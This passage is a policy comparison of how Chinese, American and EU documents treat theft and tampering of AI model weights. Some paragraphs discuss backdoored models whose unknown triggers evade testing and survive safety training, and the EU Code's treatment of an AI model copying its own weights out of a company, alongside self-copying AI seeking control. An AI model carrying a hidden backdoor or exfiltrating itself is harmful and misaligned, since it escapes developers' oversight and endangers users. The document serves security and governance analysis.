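According to SESEC, Version 2.0 reorganised the safety guidelines around the life cycle of an AI system, with technical recommendations for each stage. This structure fits the risk of tampering, which can happen at any point from training to download.

Version 2.0 also proposes that assessment of how flaws spread from foundation and open-source models "should be strengthened", as quoted by Sheehan and Singer. They find this countermeasure unsatisfying, and it is far from complete. A hospital would still need to know who should do the assessment, how to look for a backdoor with an unknown trigger, and what to do about copies already in use.

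In version 3.0, TC260 sets out the countermeasures for inherent risks, including altered and stolen weights, in section 3.1. Section 5 contains four sets of safety guidelines, on developing models (5.1), building and deploying applications (5.2), running them (5.3) and using them (5.4). Version 1.0 had separate guidelines for developers, service providers, users in key areas and general users. Grouping guidelines by activity is probably better for an organisation like a hospital, which may deploy, run and use the same system.

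Version 3.0 reportedly also goes further on open-source models. In a CCTV interview reposted by 华侨网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the interviewer described new provisions on the security of the open-source ecosystem and the supply chain, including "red lines", or prohibited conduct, for downloading and using open-source models. Rules for users make some sense because the original developer has little control over a model after releasing it.

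Testing has not caught up with the guidance. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), from China's state radio website, quotes Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, as saying that China urgently needs to fill gaps in routine professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, had written in January 2026 that AI security defences were still at an exploratory stage.

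Another expert quoted by 央广网, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, described a system that combines companies' own assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. More checks should catch more careless mistakes, but they are less certain to catch a backdoor, because all three testers can miss it if none uses the trigger.

### Which Chinese rules are binding

The framework is not law, but Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told CCTV in the interview reposted by 华侨网 that regulators can use version 3.0 as a yardstick when supervising companies. Regulators might therefore question a developer that ignored the framework's advice and then had its weights stolen, even if it had broken no rule in the framework itself.

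Two national standards cover related topics. GB/T 45654-2025, from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, covers generative AI services. The other, GB/T 45958-2025, covers AI computing platforms and took effect on 1 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued Framework for Artificial Intelligence Computing*. Its subject is close to that of item 2.1.4(a) in version 3.0 of the framework, where TC260 now lists stolen weights. The "T" in both numbers marks a recommended standard, which companies don't have to follow unless a law, regulation or contract requires them to.

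More standards are likely. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard on grading AI risks, Sheehan and Singer report. The framework grades risk by a system's level of intelligence, the nature of its application and the scale of its use. Because the last two factors depend on how people use the system, an unreleased model could get a fairly low grade even though its weights would be valuable to a thief.

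The firmest obligations come from general laws. China's Cybersecurity Law was not written with models in mind, but it binds network operators to prevent network data from being leaked, stolen or tampered with. It defines network data broadly enough that model weights on a company's server very probably count, so the duty would cover both the stealing and the tampering listed in the framework.

The Anti-Unfair Competition Law lets the owner of a trade secret sue someone who steals it, including by hacking. The owner must have taken suitable steps to keep the information secret, so access control also helps support a legal claim. The claim would be strongest against an insider who copied the weights and weaker against someone who calculated them from the model's answers, because Chinese courts do not treat reverse engineering a publicly obtained product as trade secret theft. It is debatable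 whether a model that customers can only query over the internet is such a product.

Geopolitechs observed in 2025 that the CAC had not rushed to issue new binding legislation after its generative AI rules, and was keeping its influence through TC260 and the framework's annual updates.

### What open release changes

CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a policy study of open-weight models, points out that once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't make them secret again. Access control and encryption then serve no purpose for those weights, though the developer may still want to protect its training data, code and next model.

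Tampering remains possible, and rolling back to an earlier version, as 6.1(f) recommends, can't repair copies that users hold themselves. But publication makes tampering easier to detect, because the hospital can compare its file with the developer's original.

In measure 5.5 of version 1.0, TC260 recommends making AI technologies available "under open-source terms" and developing chips, frameworks and software jointly. The measure is about supply chain security, and version 1.0 warns elsewhere that some countries may use export restrictions to cut off chips, software and tools. No single country can easily withdraw a technology that many people hold a copy of. But wide distribution also makes the technology impossible to keep secret, so measure 5.5 conflicts with efforts to prevent theft. TC260 does not discuss this trade-off or specify whether "AI technologies" includes the weights of the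 most capable models.

Chinese policy may now be setting limits on which models can be released openly. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging approach with three tiers. Developers could release basic capabilities freely, frontier capabilities would face a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. The paper attributes China's support for open weights partly to its shortage of computing power. Leading Chinese AI founders estimate that this shortage leaves China about two years behind the United States.

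Tiers would make theft matter more for top-tier models. Version 1.0 requires companies that provide models abroad to comply with export controls (4.1.2(f)), but this covers only what a company chooses to send. A model that must stay in China also needs protection from theft, and the general measures in version 1.0 provide little.

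## How do American and European documents treat the same risk?

American and European documents mostly treat theft and tampering as separate problems, and they give much more detail on theft. Some also warn that a thief could use a stolen model to cause a catastrophe, which the stealing and tampering entry in version 1.0 does not mention. However, version 1.0 covers catastrophic misuse in other items, and Western documents differ among themselves. The common claim that China treats model theft as a loss of property and the West treats it as a route to catastrophe is therefore only partly right.

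### The documents

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks that exploit the way AI models learn from data. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) covers how an AI company could stop others from stealing its weights.

The EU has two relevant texts. *Article 15* of the AI Act sets cybersecurity rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a Code of Practice, is for companies that make the most advanced general-purpose models. These companies have separate legal duties under Article 55, so the legal study *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) covers the two articles in different sections.

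Developers also write their own frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, and Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed those of twelve companies. Under one of these frameworks, Anthropic applied a stricter security standard to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons of mass destruction.

| Document | Theft and tampering | Harm feared | Attackers | Defences | Binding? |
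|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TC260, version 1.0 | One entry | Lost property and secrets, unreliable output | None named | General | No |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Separate classes | Leaked model details, wrong or unavailable output | Described by access and knowledge | Specific techniques and their limits | No |
| RAND on weights | Theft only | Lost property, harm to national security | Five classes, up to leading states | Five levels of measures | No |
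| AI Act, Article 15 | One list of attacks | Altered use, outputs or performance | "Unauthorised third parties" | General | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Mostly theft, some sabotage | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | Outside groups, insiders, AI models | Detailed | Voluntary, but supports binding duties |
| Anthropic's standard, May 2025 | Mostly theft | Weapons | Mainly skilled non-state groups | Detailed | Company policy |

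NIST's taxonomy (Vassilev et al.) includes model extraction and several ways of planting a backdoor, but leaves ordinary break-ins to other cybersecurity guides. It therefore omits the most complete kind of theft, copying the weights file. RAND covers that kind in depth but leaves out tampering. It also counts extraction and distillation as ways to steal a model, although whether distillation is theft is disputed.

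### Property or catastrophe

Companies that sign the Code of Practice commit to enough security to keep "systemic" risks acceptable. The European Commission names four such risks: weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, loss of human control and mass manipulation. It lists vulnerability to theft as a possible source of these risks.

The Code also exempts a model from its security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable one. This exemption makes sense if the aim is to prevent misuse, since a criminal could simply download the better model. It would be strange if the aim were to protect property, because a rival who stole the weaker model would still save the cost of developing it. The Code doesn't mention property, but the EU protects trade secrets through a separate directive.

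Other Western documents fit the contrast less well. RAND gives two reasons to protect weights, the developer's intellectual property and possibly national security, and notes that the commercial reason has always existed. *Model Manipulation*, the short RAND threat description, resembles the Chinese entry. It groups altering, replacing and stealing a model under one heading, and its list of consequences includes lost intellectual property, compromised systems and disrupted operations, but not weapons.

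The risks a document emphasizes seem to depend more on which models it covers than on which country it comes from. The Code and Anthropic's standard deal with the most capable models, which might help someone build a weapon. Version 1.0 and the NIST taxonomy cover every kind of model, including those that couldn't, such as a bank's loan-scoring model. Part of the apparent difference between China and the West therefore comes from comparing a general Chinese list with Western documents about frontier AI.

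TC260 also lists the main risks named in the Code. In version 1.0, it warns that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and could help attackers design cyber weapons (item 3.2.2(c)). It also covers AI that copies itself and tries to take control from humans (3.2.4(c)), and the use of AI to spread fake news and propaganda (3.2.3(b)). TC260 does not connect any of these items to theft.

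The missing link could affect how much a company spends on security. Suppose a developer expects a theft to cost it $80 million and puts the chance at 1% a year. On commercial grounds alone, it should spend no more than about $800,000 a year to remove that risk. If the thief could also use the model to help build a weapon, the harm to the public might be far greater, but the developer would not bear most of it, so a regulator who wanted developers to account for that harm would have to tell them to.

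### Which attackers the documents name

RAND divides attackers into five classes, from amateurs to the most capable states working on a top priority, because a defence that stops an amateur may not stop an intelligence agency. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords and bribing staff to an armed break-in. They used the experts' judgements to rate how feasible each method was for each class, on a scale from 1 to 5.

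Eight of the 38 attack methods are probably out of reach for the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for at least one of the two stronger ones. The ratings are rough averages of expert opinion, and the experts disagreed more about states than about weaker attackers. They broadly agreed that insiders are a serious danger and that nobody knows how feasible AI-specific methods such as extraction and distillation are.

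The Code requires its signatories to plan, at a minimum, for an outside group about as capable as ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. Signatories must also plan for insiders and any other attackers they expect. The European Commission doesn't name states, so each company has to decide whether it expects a state to attack.

The Code's definition of insiders includes AI models, because a model might copy its own weights out of the company. In version 1.0 of China's framework, an AI that copies itself falls under loss of control, which is separate from the entry on theft. The Code's approach has a practical advantage, since some barriers can stop both a dishonest employee and a misbehaving model.

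Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers by their access and knowledge. An attacker with "query access" can only send inputs and read the answers, which is enough to try to extract the model. One with "model control" can change the parameters and plant a backdoor. This approach helps a bank that doesn't know who might attack it but does know what its customers and staff can reach.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. It is unclear whether this covers an employee with valid access, such as the intern in the ByteDance case. The wording also fits theft poorly, because copying a model doesn't alter it. The article does list "confidentiality attacks" among the threats for developers to address where appropriate, but that term could mean stealing the model, its training data or both.

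### How specific the defences are

RAND defines five security levels, one for each class of attacker. A company at level 3 should withstand the first three classes. RAND generally placed each measure at the lowest level where it was needed. Level 3 includes interfaces that let staff use the weights without being able to copy them. This is possible because most work with a model doesn't require reading the whole file.

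RAND focused on weights partly because the architecture is harder to keep secret. More people need to know the architecture, and an engineer can memorize it. The entry in version 1.0 of the framework covers "parameters, structures, and functions", so TC260 set itself a wider task than RAND did, but gave much less detail about how to do it.

The Code is also specific. Its signatories keep a register of every device that stores unreleased weights, receive alerts if someone copies them to an unmanaged device, and review who has access at least every six months. They encrypt stored weights and decrypt them only into temporary memory. Where appropriate, they also run the model inside a protected part of the hardware ("confidential computing"), which protects the weights during use, when ordinary encryption can't. A company that discovers a serious breach in which someone took model weights should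 report it within five days.

Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls in May 2025, including a rule that two people must approve access to model weights. It also limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. RAND notes that frontier models can take up terabytes, which makes theft easier to detect or prevent. At 10 megabits per second, copying one terabyte would take more than nine days, so the company would have time to notice.

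Both the Code and Anthropic's standard give less attention to tampering. To reduce the risk of sabotage, the Code's signatories check training data for signs of tampering. The Code's list of security measures omits signing model files and comparing the weights with a trusted copy, although either would reveal a direct change to the weights.

Vassilev and colleagues offer more on tampering, but much of it is discouraging. They report that a backdoor can survive both fine-tuning and additional safety training. Some tools try to work out the trigger or inspect the model for signs of a backdoor, but most were designed for image classifiers with a fixed trigger. The researchers call protection against poisoned models from suppliers "a critical open problem".

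They also suggest treating a model as an untrusted part of a larger system. A hospital could follow this advice by having a doctor read every scan, even when the model finds no tumour. The backdoor would still be there, but it would be less likely to leave a patient untreated.

### Which documents are binding

Article 15 is the only text in the table that directly creates legal duties, and they do not apply yet. According to the law firm Cooley, an amending regulation that extended the deadlines for high-risk systems took effect on 27 July 2026. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The delay was partly meant to let companies see the technical standards before they had to comply.

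The Code is voluntary, but it gives companies one way to meet their binding duties under Article 55. Companies that don't follow it must meet those duties another way. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

Voluntary documents can also gain influence when regulators refer to them. Companies that sign the Code must report how far their security matches relevant guidance, and the European Commission gives the RAND report as an example of such guidance. Stelling and colleagues note that new laws increasingly build developers' own frameworks into reporting requirements. TC260's framework can gain influence in a similar way, through Chinese technical standards.

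### Should theft and tampering be one risk?

The main argument for grouping theft and tampering is that one intrusion can permit both. Someone who steals an administrator's password may be able to copy the weights, change them, or both. Access controls and background checks help against either, and a company that discovers one should look for the other. If separate teams handle the two risks, each may investigate only its own half of the incident.

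Vassilev and colleagues point out that model extraction is often a step towards another attack, because an attacker who knows the weights can design a more powerful one. For example, a thief could test thousands of altered images on a stolen copy, where the owner can't see the attempts, and then use the most effective ones against the original.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, addresses model stealing and tampering together. It requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes and transfers.

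The case for separating theft from tampering is that secrecy and integrity need different defences. A digital signature reveals changes to a file but doesn't stop anyone from reading it, and a limit on outgoing data slows down a thief but doesn't stop an employee from editing the weights in place.

Some defences conflict. Keeping several clean copies of a model makes it easier to recover from tampering, but each copy is another file that could be stolen. RAND includes less secure copies of sensitive data among its 38 routes to theft.

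The Code's exemption is designed for theft but also covers tampering, where it can fail. If a better model is available to download, stealing a weaker one adds little to the risk of misuse. But sabotaging the weaker model could still harm its users, and the exemption removes the Code's measures against both theft and sabotage.

Grouping stealing and tampering therefore makes sense when a company is deciding who should have access or investigating a break-in. It works less well for choosing defences, because a single measure can leave half of the risk uncovered. Version 1.0 of the framework has this problem, as it matches the whole entry to one technical measure.

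### How China and the United States see each other

TC260 and American officials describe opposite dangers. Item 3.1.3(c) of version 1.0 warns that "certain countries" may use export restrictions and other coercive measures to hold back development and disrupt the AI supply chain, which could cut China off from chips, software and tools. American officials worry that China will gain access to advanced technology, including models.

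In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have placed the weights of the most capable closed models under export control. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule. American agencies still present Chinese acquisition of models as a threat, most recently in their September 2026 advisory on distillation.

The American argument is strongest for models with military or cyber uses, which a rival state could run without the developer's safeguards. States are also the most capable of stealing models. RAND cites a remark by Christopher Wray, then FBI director, implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers.

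The Chinese argument is strongest for ordinary civilian uses. A restriction on chips can affect a company that makes hospital software as well as one that works for the army, even if neither has stolen anything. However, TC260 does not reject export controls in principle, since in version 1.0 it tells Chinese developers to follow them when providing models abroad. It objects to countries using such measures unilaterally to obstruct others.

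Chinese developers also have reason to fear foreign states. To show the scale of state hacking, RAND cites 231 cyber operations by American spy agencies in 2011 and at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in the US defence budget for 2020. The entry in version 1.0 of China's framework doesn't specify an attacker, so it covers foreign intelligence services as well as domestic competitors.

The two fears may reinforce each other. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so a country that can't buy enough chips to train its own has more to gain from stealing one. If it steals one, the country that restricted the chips has a stronger argument for further restrictions.
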